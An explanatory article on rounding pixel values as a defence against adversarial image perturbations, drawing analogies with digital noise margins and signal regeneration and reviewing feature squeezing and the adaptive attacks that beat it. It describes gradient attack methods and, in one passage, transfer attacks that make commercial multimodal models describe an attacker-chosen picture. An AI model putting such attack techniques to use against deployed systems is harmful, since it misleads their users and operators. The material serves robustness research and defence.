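# Digital thresholding and input quantisation as a defence against adversarial perturbations

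## What are adversarial perturbations and input quantisation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take in the brightness values of a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An attacker changes the label by altering many of those values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Input quantisation, one of the simplest defences, rounds each value to the nearest of a few allowed levels before the picture reaches the model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes.

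Digital electronics gives some reason to hope that input quantisation can remove adversarial perturbations. A digital receiver compares each incoming voltage with a threshold and outputs a high or low, so noise smaller than the noise margin (the largest disturbance a valid signal can undergo without changing its meaning) does not affect the output. An adversarial perturbation is also a small disturbance, so thresholding might remove it from a picture too. Whether it does depends on how the attacker changes the picture, which is rather different from how noise changes a voltage.

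### How small changes add up

A classifier computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest one. With only two labels a single score is enough, say positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". In the simplest kind of model, a linear one, each input value xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, fixed during training, and the score is the sum of the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The gradient of the score is a list with one number per input value, giving how fast the score changes as that value increases. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. A neural network passes the input through many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear functions in between, so its gradient varies from picture to picture, but a standard procedure called backpropagation computes it efficiently.

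Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The score is +0.5, so the answer is "cat". An attacker then changes each pixel by 0.01, one per cent of the range, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the thousand changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the answer becomes "dog". On a ten-pixel picture, the same changes would lower the score by only 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule that if the attacker may change each of n values by ε, and the weights have average size m, the score can change by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays the same.

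Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √1000, or 0.03, a thirtieth of the attacker's effect. Random testing is a poor guide to attacks for a related reason, which is that an attacker searches for failures that random trials rarely find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million of them.

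An attacker can change many values in a real picture. The three datasets that researchers use most in this field are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MNIST, the easiest, has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 values.

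The linear sum shows how tiny changes accumulate, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that ordinary inputs and their attacked versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. Linearity therefore doesn't fully explain the vulnerability, though attacks that assume it still work very well.

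### The attacker's budget

Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so researchers set a budget, ε, for the size of the change. They write the attacked input as x + δ, where x is the original input, and require the size of the perturbation δ to be at most ε. Three measures of size are common.

- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may touch every pixel, each by at most ε.
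- **ℓ2** is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- **ℓ0** is the number of values changed, however large each change.

The thousand-pixel attack above has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of 0.32 and an ℓ0 size of 1,000. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 by all three measures. Attacks on real classifiers also differ widely. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured several on CIFAR-10 in *Feature Squeezing*. One ℓ∞ attack altered over 99% of the pixels by at most 0.008, while one ℓ0 attack altered about 2% of them by up to 0.65 on average. Rounding might plausibly remove a change of 0.008 but is unlikely to remove one of 0.65, so the case for input quantisation mostly concerns ℓ∞ attacks. From here on, "budget" alone means the ℓ∞ budget.

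Budgets are usually given in units of 1/255, because an ordinary 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, and both figures became standard. MNIST digits stay legible under the much larger budget because they are nearly pure black and white. Above 0.5, Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

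Real attackers don't have to respect any of these limits. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited" but defend them because a model that fails under a small ℓ∞ budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, since the model could still fail under those conditions.

### How gradient attacks work

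To attack a network, one needs to know which way to push each pixel, and the gradient gives exactly that. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, the number L that training tries to make small and that grows as the answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every value moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the best possible attack on the linear cat-and-dog model, but only a good guess on a network, because the gradient changes as the values move.

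Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves each value by a small α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit. Then it recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and up to 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

Even FGSM, the crude version, sharply reduces the accuracy of undefended models. It took an MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known demonstration, in which a network confidently labels a panda as a gibbon after a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Newer models are no more robust. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026)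 reports that 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 3/255 cut the accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, from 94.89% to zero.

Hiding the gradient doesn't help much either, because perturbations often transfer, meaning an attacker can compute one on freely available models and use it on another. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to try to make commercial models describe a picture of the attacker's choosing instead of the one they were shown. Their strongest attack succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. They trained their perturbation generator for a budget of 16/255. When they tested a smaller version of the attack on open models, its success rate fell from 69.0% at that budget to 25.4% at 8/255.

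### Rounding the input

A quantiser with k evenly spaced levels on the range from 0 to 1 computes

Q(x) = floor((k − 1)x + 0.5) / (k − 1)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The formula stretches the range to run from 0 to k − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and shrinks it back. Neighbouring levels are one step apart, Δ = 1/(k − 1), and the thresholds lie halfway between them.

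Suppose a pixel has the value 0.34 and the attacker raises it by 0.03, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget. With two levels, 0 and 1, the only threshold is 0.5, so both 0.34 and 0.37 become 0 and the perturbation is removed. With eight levels, the step is 1/7, about 0.143, and one of the thresholds is 0.357, which lies between the two values. The clean pixel is rounded down to 2/7, or 0.286, and the attacked pixel is rounded up to 3/7, or 0.429. The difference between them grows from 0.03 to 0.143, almost five times as large.

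Two levels look better on this pixel, but they also turned a mid-grey 0.34 into solid black. Coarse rounding removes detail from the picture along with the perturbation. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives a toy example with one-pixel pictures, where one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 sends both classes to 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. Levels need not be evenly spaced, and the paper goes on to choose them from the data.

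The evenly spaced kind is called bit-depth reduction, because i bits can represent 2ⁱ levels. An ordinary 8-bit image is therefore already quantised to 256 levels. Xu and colleagues, who used the rule above in a scheme for detecting attacks, found it hard to see any difference in colour pictures down to about four bits. At four bits there are 16 levels and the step is 17/255, so a pixel exactly on a level can change by anything less than 8.5/255 in either direction without being rounded to another level. This is slightly more than the standard budget of 8/255, so on that arithmetic the defence looks very promising. It also has an argument of principle behind it. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its inputs, and quantisation enforces something like this by making the precision coarse.

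In machine learning, quantisation more commonly means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, to save memory and run the model faster. This changes the model rather than its inputs, and it raises different security questions. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), for example, is about how compressing the weights interferes with methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.

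### What the attacker knows

There are two ways to attack a model that has a quantiser in front of it. In an unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation as if the quantiser were not there. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works, including its thresholds, and designs the perturbation to get through it. An unaware attacker may still know everything else. In their first tests, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model but no knowledge of the rounding.

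Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. When Belousov and colleagues put plain three-level rounding in front of their DINOv2 classifier, clean accuracy fell from 94.89% to 85.85%, while accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 80.08%. This is a large gain for such a simple defence, but the attack did not take the rounding into account.

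Carlini and colleagues regard surviving an attack designed without knowledge of the defence as the "absolute bare-minimum". They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system, because details of how it works tend to leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore requires that the adaptive attack come after the defence is complete, so that nobody can patch the defence against it. Even adaptive tests are easy to get wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, all of which had come with an attempt at adaptive evaluation.

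A quantiser's apparent robustness deserves particular suspicion. The output of Q is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that naively follows the gradient through Q will fail whether or not a harmful perturbation exists. Attackers can get round this with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for Q when computing the gradient.

### Adversarial training

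The defence that quantisation has to compete with is adversarial training: attack the model during training and teach it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the model's parameters θ and the perturbation,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. The inner part finds the worst perturbation within the budget, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the model to cope with it.

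Adding random noise to the training pictures protects a network much less than training it on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by randomly shifting each pixel up or down by the maximum amount allowed to the attacker. The network trained on these noisy pictures still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM examples.

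On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) later examined 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and, at the same perturbation limit, 75.28% robust accuracy against a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean pictures correctly, so the protection lowers clean accuracy by about six points and still leaves roughly a quarter of pictures open to attack.

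Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, and Belousov and colleagues call it prohibitive at the scale on which companies now train large vision models. It cannot help someone who has to run a finished model without changing it. A quantiser, by contrast, is one line of arithmetic applied to the input, and it leaves the model unchanged.

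## How does a digital receiver remove noise by thresholding?

A wire can carry any voltage in its range, but designers of digital circuits agree to use only a few. The receiver removes noise by treating any voltage close to an agreed level as that level.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* start with a system without thresholds, which sends a black-and-white picture as a varying voltage, with 0 V for black, 1 V for white and the voltages in between for greys. The signal passes through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it, and each block adds a small error e to the voltage V. The picture comes out blurred, and no later block can repair it, because V + e is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors accumulate, so a longer chain gives a worse picture.

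### Four voltages and two margins

An obvious way to remove noise is to send only two voltages, low for 0 and high for 1, and have the receiver compare each voltage it receives with a single threshold. Every voltage is then read as 0 or 1, but voltages just below and just above the threshold are very hard to tell apart. To always distinguish them correctly, a receiver would need precision components and a carefully controlled environment.

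The lecture notes therefore put a gap, called the forbidden zone, between the two ranges, and designers do not specify how the receiver behaves there. The receiver's actual threshold can lie anywhere in this gap, so it can drift with temperature or differ between chips within that range, and the receiver still reads valid signals correctly.

That still leaves no room for noise on the wire. If a sender outputs a 0 at the very edge of the forbidden zone, the slightest disturbance pushes it in. Senders therefore have to meet tighter limits than receivers, which makes four voltages in all:

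- **VOL** is the highest voltage a sender may output for a 0.
- **VIL** is the highest voltage a receiver must still read as a 0.
- **VIH** is the lowest voltage a receiver must still read as a 1.
- **VOH** is the lowest voltage a sender may output for a 1.

They rise in that order, and the forbidden zone runs from VIL to VIH. The noise margins are the gaps between what senders may output and what receivers must accept:

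low margin = VIL − VOL

high margin = VOH − VIH

A device obeys the static discipline if valid inputs always produce valid outputs once the device has settled. Any circuit made of such devices also obeys it, as long as the connections contain no loops, so engineers can build very large circuits without rechecking the voltages as the circuit grows.

MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a set of worked problems, applies these rules to a device that runs between 0 and 5 V. One solution sets VOL at 0.5 V, VIL at 1 V, VIH at 3.5 V and VOH at 4 V. Both margins are then 0.5 V, and the forbidden zone spans 2.5 V, half the range.

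The device is an inverter, which outputs a 1 when it receives a 0, and a 0 when it receives a 1. Suppose a sender outputs 0.5 V for a 0 and noise on the wire adds 0.4 V. The inverter receives 0.9 V, which is below VIL, so it outputs at least 4 V. Noise on the next wire subtracts 0.4 V, so a second inverter receives at least 3.6 V. This is above VIH, so the second inverter outputs 0.5 V or less, which is no higher than the voltage originally sent, despite two disturbances of 0.4 V.

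If the first disturbance had been 0.6 V, the inverter would have received 1.1 V, which is inside the forbidden zone, and the guarantee would no longer have applied, though the inverter might well have worked correctly anyway. The MIT solutions show that a better choice of the four voltages gives the same inverter margins of up to two thirds of a volt.

### Why the gate needs gain

Gain is the change in a device's output voltage for each volt of change at its input. It has to be low near the agreed levels and high between them.

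The clearest example is a buffer, a gate that outputs the same bit it receives. If it uses the four voltages above, it must turn every valid low input, from 0 to 1 V, into an output between 0 and 0.5 V. It removes noise by squeezing this one-volt range into half a volt or less, which means its average gain over the range is at most one half.

The output must rise from 0.5 V or less to 4 V or more while the input rises only from 1 V to 3.5 V. The output therefore changes by at least 3.5 V for a 2.5 V change in input, an average gain of at least 1.4. For any choice of levels with positive noise margins, the average gain must exceed one, because the distance between VOL and VOH equals the forbidden zone plus the two margins. A device whose gain never exceeds one therefore has no noise margin. This rules out circuits made only of resistors, capacitors and inductors, but transistors can supply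 the gain.

However, the steep middle of the curve enlarges any disturbance that lands there. Input quantisation is the extreme case, with zero gain between thresholds and infinite gain at them, which is why eight-level rounding enlarged the perturbation in the earlier pixel example.

A digital system can use more than two levels, but a device needs a separate flat region to restore each one. One of the MIT problems describes a three-level system on a 10-volt range, in which senders output 0–1 V, 4–6 V or 9–10 V. Margins of 1 V leave two forbidden zones, from 2 to 3 V and from 7 to 8 V.

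Engineers do not fully agree on where to set the limits VIL and VIH. A common method places them where the gain has a magnitude of one. Hauser (1993), in *Noise margin criteria for digital logic circuits*, rejects this as unreliable and prefers to maximise the product of the two margins. Others start from a worst case, such as an infinitely long chain of gates with noise between them or a flip-flop (two inverters that drive each other and so store one bit). Lohstroh, Seevinck and De Groot (1983), in *Worst-case static noise margin criteria for logic circuits and their mathematical equivalence*, show that the chain and the flip-flop give the same worst-case margin.

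### Restoration at every stage

The classic account of the value of restoring a signal is a telephone engineering paper, *The Philosophy of PCM* (Oliver, Pierce and Shannon, 1948). It describes pulse code modulation, which measures a speech signal at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, and sends the number of that level as a group of on-off pulses. Seven pulses are enough for 128 levels. Repeaters along the line detect the pulses and send out fresh ones, which engineers call regeneration. The rounding introduces an error once, at the start, but the signal can then travel any distance without getting worse, provided that the noise at each repeater is small enough for it to detect the pulses correctly.

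In an example line with 100 hops, each hop adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ, and the pulses are tall enough to put the signal 6σ from the threshold.

Each analogue amplifier makes up for the loss in the wire but also amplifies all the earlier noise. The standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of hops, so after 100 hops it is 10σ. The threshold is then only 0.6 standard deviations from the signal level, and the receiver at the far end gets about 27% of the pulses wrong.

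With regenerating repeaters, each hop starts with a clean pulse. The chance that noise exceeds 6σ in the wrong direction is about one in a billion. According to Oliver and colleagues, if a small fraction p of pulses goes wrong on each hop, a fraction of about mp goes wrong over m hops. Over 100 hops, about 1 pulse in 10 million goes wrong.

Both lines end in a thresholding receiver, but on the amplified line the noise has accumulated by the time the signal arrives, and thresholding can't separate the two. To match the regenerated line's error rate, the amplified line would need pulses almost nine times as tall, which takes about 75 times the power. The regenerated line needs pulses only 12% taller to bring the error rate of all 100 hops down to that of one. Oliver and colleagues write that the requirements on each link are "almost independent of the total length of the system".

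The error rate also falls steeply as the signal gets stronger. For a line carrying 100,000 pulses a second, they calculate one error every tenth of a second at a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.4 decibels and one every three months at 23 decibels, which requires less than four times the signal power.

Real lines came close to this ideal. *Experimental Digital Repeatered Line*, a Bell System paper from 1966, reports error rates below one in ten billion through ten repeatered links. *Timing in a Long Chain of Regenerative Binary Repeaters* (1958) points out that noise disturbs the timing of pulses as well as their amplitude, so a repeater has to restore both.

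### Conditions of the guarantee

*Statistics of Regenerative Digital Transmission* (1958) defines an ideal repeater as a staircase function, the same shape as the quantiser Q, applied at regular instants. If noise and distortion never push the signal outside its level's interval at those instants, transmission is error-free over any number of hops. The disturbance can have any statistics as long as it stays below the margin.

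The sender must also output only the agreed levels. Meacham and Peterson (1948), in *An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation System of Toll Quality*, say that a repeater can make received pulses as good as new, but that nobody can fully repair a signal that has no standard values of amplitude and time. A repeater can restore a pulse only because the pulse's standard form is fixed in advance. Whether the pixels of a photograph meet the same condition is a separate question.

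Receivers must also share the same limits on valid voltages, which is difficult because no two gates are identical. Keller, Bhargav and colleagues, in *Quantifying Near-Threshold CMOS Circuit Robustness*, simulated 100 copies of one inverter at a supply of 0.2 V, far below its normal 1.1 V. Small manufacturing differences spread the thresholds so widely that some copies read an input of 0.1 V as a clean 0 and others read it as a clean 1. No single pair of limits VIL and VIH could work for all the copies.

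The static discipline does not constrain a device's output when its input is in the forbidden zone. The device may output a 0, a 1 or something in between, and the same input may produce different outputs at different times.

### Metastability

Designers cannot keep every signal out of the forbidden zone. A key press, or a message from a machine with its own clock, can arrive just as the receiver samples the wire, while the voltage is still changing between levels. A flip-flop that captures such a voltage can hover between its two stable states, a condition called metastability.

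The usual picture is a ball near the top of a hill, which will roll down one side or the other but may take a while to start. UMBC's *Digital Abstraction and Noise*, another set of course notes, gives the formula. If v(0) is the starting distance from the balance point, the distance after time t is

v(t) = v(0) · e^(Kt)

where K depends on the circuit. The closer the start is to perfect balance, the longer the flip-flop takes to reach a valid level. For one family of chips from 1989, K is about 4.6 per nanosecond, so a start a thousand times closer to balance adds 1.5 nanoseconds. There is no upper limit, because the start can always be closer still. Meanwhile, one part of the circuit may read the hovering voltage as a 0 and another part may read it as a 1.

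Better circuits can shorten the wait for a decision but cannot guarantee a maximum. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no physical device can turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time for every input. He names the principle after the philosopher Jean Buridan, whose proverbial ass starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

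One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at x. If it starts at either bale, it stays there. If its position after a fixed time t varies continuously with x, then that position takes every value between 0 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. So for any t, even one long enough for the ass to starve, some starting points leave the ass between the bales.

The usual attempt to escape the problem, adding a rule such as "if undecided, go left", fails because the ass then has to decide whether it is undecided, which is another discrete decision about a continuous quantity. Random noise doesn't help either. Noise makes it almost impossible to balance the ass on purpose, but Lamport points out that if the ass starts at a random place, vibrations are as likely to push it towards the balance point as away from it. The argument depends on continuity, which Lamport defends as a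 general feature of physical theories but doesn't prove.

In practice, engineers give the flip-flop time to settle. The chance that it still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time, and for the K above, each extra nanosecond cuts that chance by a factor of 100. Designers often connect two flip-flops in a row, so that the second samples the first's output only after the first has had a full clock cycle to settle.

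Most decisions inside a computer avoid the problem because they depend on stored bits, whose voltages are already in one of the two valid ranges. The problem arises when a computer takes input from the outside world, and Lamport gives video input as an example. A program that rounds the pixels of a stored picture compares numbers that are already digital, so it always finishes on time.

### Does it matter whether the disturbance is random?

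The static discipline doesn't involve probabilities, so its guarantee holds whether a disturbance is random or chosen by an attacker. If a sender outputs at most 0.5 V for a 0 and the disturbance is less than 0.5 V, the receiver gets less than 1 V, whatever caused the disturbance and whatever an attacker knew about the circuit. A common objection to comparing digital circuits with attacked classifiers is that circuit noise is random while an attacker chooses the perturbation. This objection does apply to error rates, which depend on how the noise is distributed.

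The figure of 1 in 10 million applies only to random noise that follows a bell curve. Such noise exceeds 6σ about once in a billion pulses, but someone who can add a disturbance that large at will can cause an error every time.

Suppose an attacker pushes the signal towards the threshold by σ on every hop of the 100-hop line. On the amplified line, the pushes add up just as the thousand small pixel changes did in the linear classifier. They total 7σ after seven hops and carry the signal across the threshold, even without random noise. On the regenerated line, each repeater removes one push before the next arrives, so the pushes alone never cause an error. But each push uses up σ of the margin. This leaves 5σ for random noise and raises the error rate over the whole line from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 35,000. Oliver and colleagues make the same allowance when they require the peak interference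 and the peak noise together to stay below half the pulse height.

Much of the noise in a digital chip comes from the chip's own activity, for instance when a voltage change on one wire disturbs its neighbour. Keller and colleagues put this switching noise several orders of magnitude above the physical noise of the components. Because it depends on what the chip is computing, it isn't random in the ordinary sense, and a bell curve describes it poorly.

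Chip designers therefore check the worst case. *Noise in Deep Submicron Digital Design* (Shepard and Narayanan, 1996) describes a method that assumes all the wires near a given point switch at once, and that noise from different sources arrives at the worst allowable moment. Designers who use it treat the chip's own noise almost as if an opponent had arranged it. The method can be too cautious, because gates respond slowly and tolerate short pulses better than steady offsets of the same height.

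Thresholding doesn't protect a circuit against a disturbance larger than the noise margin. An attacker with physical access can deliberately cause one, for instance by briefly changing the supply voltage or firing a strong electromagnetic pulse close to the chip. Designers can use the static discipline to determine how much interference a circuit can tolerate, but they need shielding, filters and restricted physical access to keep interference below that limit.

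### Error-correcting codes

If a disturbance exceeds the margin, the receiver may misread a bit. Error-correcting codes can repair such mistakes by leaving gaps between whole messages, much as the forbidden zone leaves a gap between voltages.

The simplest code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one bit flips and the receiver gets 010, it chooses the nearest valid word, 000. Two of the eight possible three-bit words are valid, and the other six lie between them.

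The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two valid words differ, so the three-bit code has d = 3. Suppose t symbols of a word change on the way. The received word then differs from the one sent in t places, and from every other valid word in at least d − t. The nearest valid word is certain to be the right one when t is smaller than d − t, so the code corrects any

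floor((d − 1) / 2)

symbol errors. A distance of 3 or 4 corrects one error, and a distance of 5 corrects two.

This guarantee also holds against an attacker, who can never change the message by flipping any one of the three bits but can always change it by flipping two. If each bit instead flips at random with a probability of 1%, the receiver gets the message wrong about once in 3,400 times. As before, only this error rate depends on randomness.

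The protection reduces capacity, since the three-bit code sends three bits to carry one. More efficient codes exist, such as the Hamming code, which carries four bits of data in seven and also corrects any single error. In every case, the sender has to build in the gaps between valid messages before the disturbance arrives. If all eight three-bit words were valid messages, one flipped bit would turn one valid message into another, and the receiver could not detect the error.

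## Does an attacker who knows the thresholds defeat the defence?

An attacker who knows the thresholds mostly defeats the defence on colour pictures, but rounding to two levels still gives some protection on black-and-white digits. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over feature squeezing, the detection scheme of Xu and colleagues, and from a general 2018 method for attacking through a quantiser.

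### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues reasoned that image formats allow more pixel values than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter a picture. People read a handwritten digit just as easily in black and white as in 256 shades of grey. If the classifier sees only a few values per pixel, many different pictures become identical to it, so the attacker has fewer distinct pictures to search through. Xu and colleagues call any operation that merges pictures like this a squeezer. They tried bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing, which replace each pixel with a value computed from other pixels. A median filter, for instance, takes the middle value in a small window, which removes isolated specks.

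Xu and colleagues proposed rounding as part of a detector, not as a defence on its own. The detector runs the classifier on the original picture and on a squeezed copy. Each run gives a list of probabilities, one per label, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. If the original comes out as 90% cat and 10% dog, and the squeezed copy as 20% cat and 80% dog, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Scores range from 0, for identical lists, to 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest of their scores. It rejects any picture whose score exceeds a fixed alarm level, which Xu and colleagues set from clean pictures alone, aiming for false alarms on no more than 5% of them.

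Xu and colleagues tested the squeezers against eleven attacks that took no account of them, running each on 100 correctly classified pictures per dataset. The strongest were those of Carlini and Wagner (CW below), which search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They have a version for each of the three measures of size. The table gives the accuracy Xu and colleagues measured without and with rounding.

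| Attack | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% → 99.3% | 94.8% → 93.1% | 69.7% → 68.0% |
| FGSM | 54% → 92% | 15% → 21% | 1% → 5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 9% → 87% | 8% → 29% | 0% → 4% |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 0% → 100% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 66% |
| CW, ℓ2 | 0% → 83% | 0% → 84% | 10% → 84% |
| CW, ℓ0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 38% |

The jump from 0% to 100% on MNIST occurs because nearly every pixel of a digit is close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot raise a pixel from below 0.2 to the threshold of 0.5. The ℓ0 attack, however, changes a few pixels by almost the full range, so they cross the threshold and rounding does not correct them.

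Among the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on colour images, rounding was least effective against FGSM and its iterated version, the two crudest. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make larger changes than the others. That explanation fits FGSM but not the iterated version, whose largest change on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.008, compared with at least 0.012 for the CW ℓ∞ attack. Rounding still undid the CW ℓ∞ attack more often, so something other than size must matter as well. Xu and colleagues did not think rounding worked well enough on colour images to be a stand-alone defence, even against attackers who never adapt.

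The full detector did better, catching 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of clean images. But on CIFAR-10 nearly all of this came from smoothing. A median filter alone caught 84% of the attacks there, while the best bit depth alone caught 45%. Rounding accounted for most of the detections only on MNIST, where the one-bit quantiser alone caught 90%.

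Xu and colleagues also pointed out an easy way to beat one-bit rounding. If every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51, a person sees uniform grey, but the quantiser turns 0.49 into black and 0.51 into white. An attacker can therefore hide any black-and-white picture in the grey one. Rounding alone would not catch this trick, but the detector would, because the classifier gives very different answers for the grey picture and its rounded copy.

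### An attack that knows about the rounding

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and feature squeezing was their first case. Their attacker knows the model, the squeezers and the thresholds. The attack is a version of Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for a picture x′ that makes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation. J is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier comes closer to a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two.

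The quantiser supplies no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran the search on the classifier alone. After every step they rounded the current picture and checked whether the classifier mislabelled the rounded copy. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful picture closest to the original. The search never aimed at the thresholds and relied, in their words, on "stumbling across" pictures that stayed adversarial after rounding.

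Even so, the attack succeeded on every MNIST picture at one bit, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 3.86, compared with 1.38 for the undefended model. At two bits the mean distortion was only 1.69, and at four bits it was 1.39, practically the same as with no defence. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues tested three bits, which Xu and colleagues had recommended in an early version of their work. The attack again succeeded on every picture, with a mean distortion of 0.945, compared with 0.214 for the undefended model.

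A distortion of 0.945, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 4/255, and a distortion of 0.214 changes each by about 1/255. Rounding forced the attacker to make changes about four times as large, but they were still too small to see. On MNIST, a distortion of 3.86 could push about 60 black pixels just past the threshold at 0.5. An attack of that form would be easy to notice in a picture of only 784 pixels, although He and colleagues describe the distortions as very small.

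They then attacked a detector that combined rounding with a median filter. The search followed gradients through the original and the smoothed picture, ignored the rounded one, and kept only results with a low enough detector score. It beat the detector on every MNIST picture, at a mean distortion of 4.76, and on every CIFAR-10 picture. The attacked CIFAR-10 pictures had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so the detector rated them less suspicious on average.

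The mean distortion in that CIFAR-10 test was 0.601, less than the 0.945 for three-bit rounding alone. This is odd, because the detector includes the same rounding and should be harder to defeat. A low score means that the classifier gave nearly the same wrong answer for the rounded and unrounded pictures, so most of these pictures should defeat plain rounding too. The 0.945 figure therefore probably overstates the distortion needed to defeat three-bit rounding, and a better search would have found smaller perturbations.

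An appendix by He and colleagues describes a different attack that searches directly among the rounded pictures. It gives each pixel a probability for every allowed level, samples pictures from those probabilities, and uses gradients to adjust them. The attack also succeeded on every MNIST picture at every bit depth from one to seven, but it needed larger changes, with a mean distortion of 7.49 at one bit.

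### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their own MNIST classifier and the final version of their detector. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong label would do. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, it fell to 44% or 24%, depending on the label. They attribute the drop to a better classifier and a much stricter detection threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, some 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

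Xu and colleagues objected mainly to the size of the changes. The attack by He and colleagues put no limit on how much any one pixel could change, and when it succeeded, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 of the range from black to white. When Xu and colleagues capped every change at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on 1% of pictures if any wrong label counted and on none if it had to produce a particular label.

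The reply is at least partly convincing on MNIST. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold, and a digit has few of those. But the 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack was designed to find perturbations with a small ℓ2 size, and Xu and colleagues cut them down to the ℓ∞ budget afterwards. An attack designed for the ℓ∞ budget from the beginning would concentrate on the grey pixels and might succeed more often.

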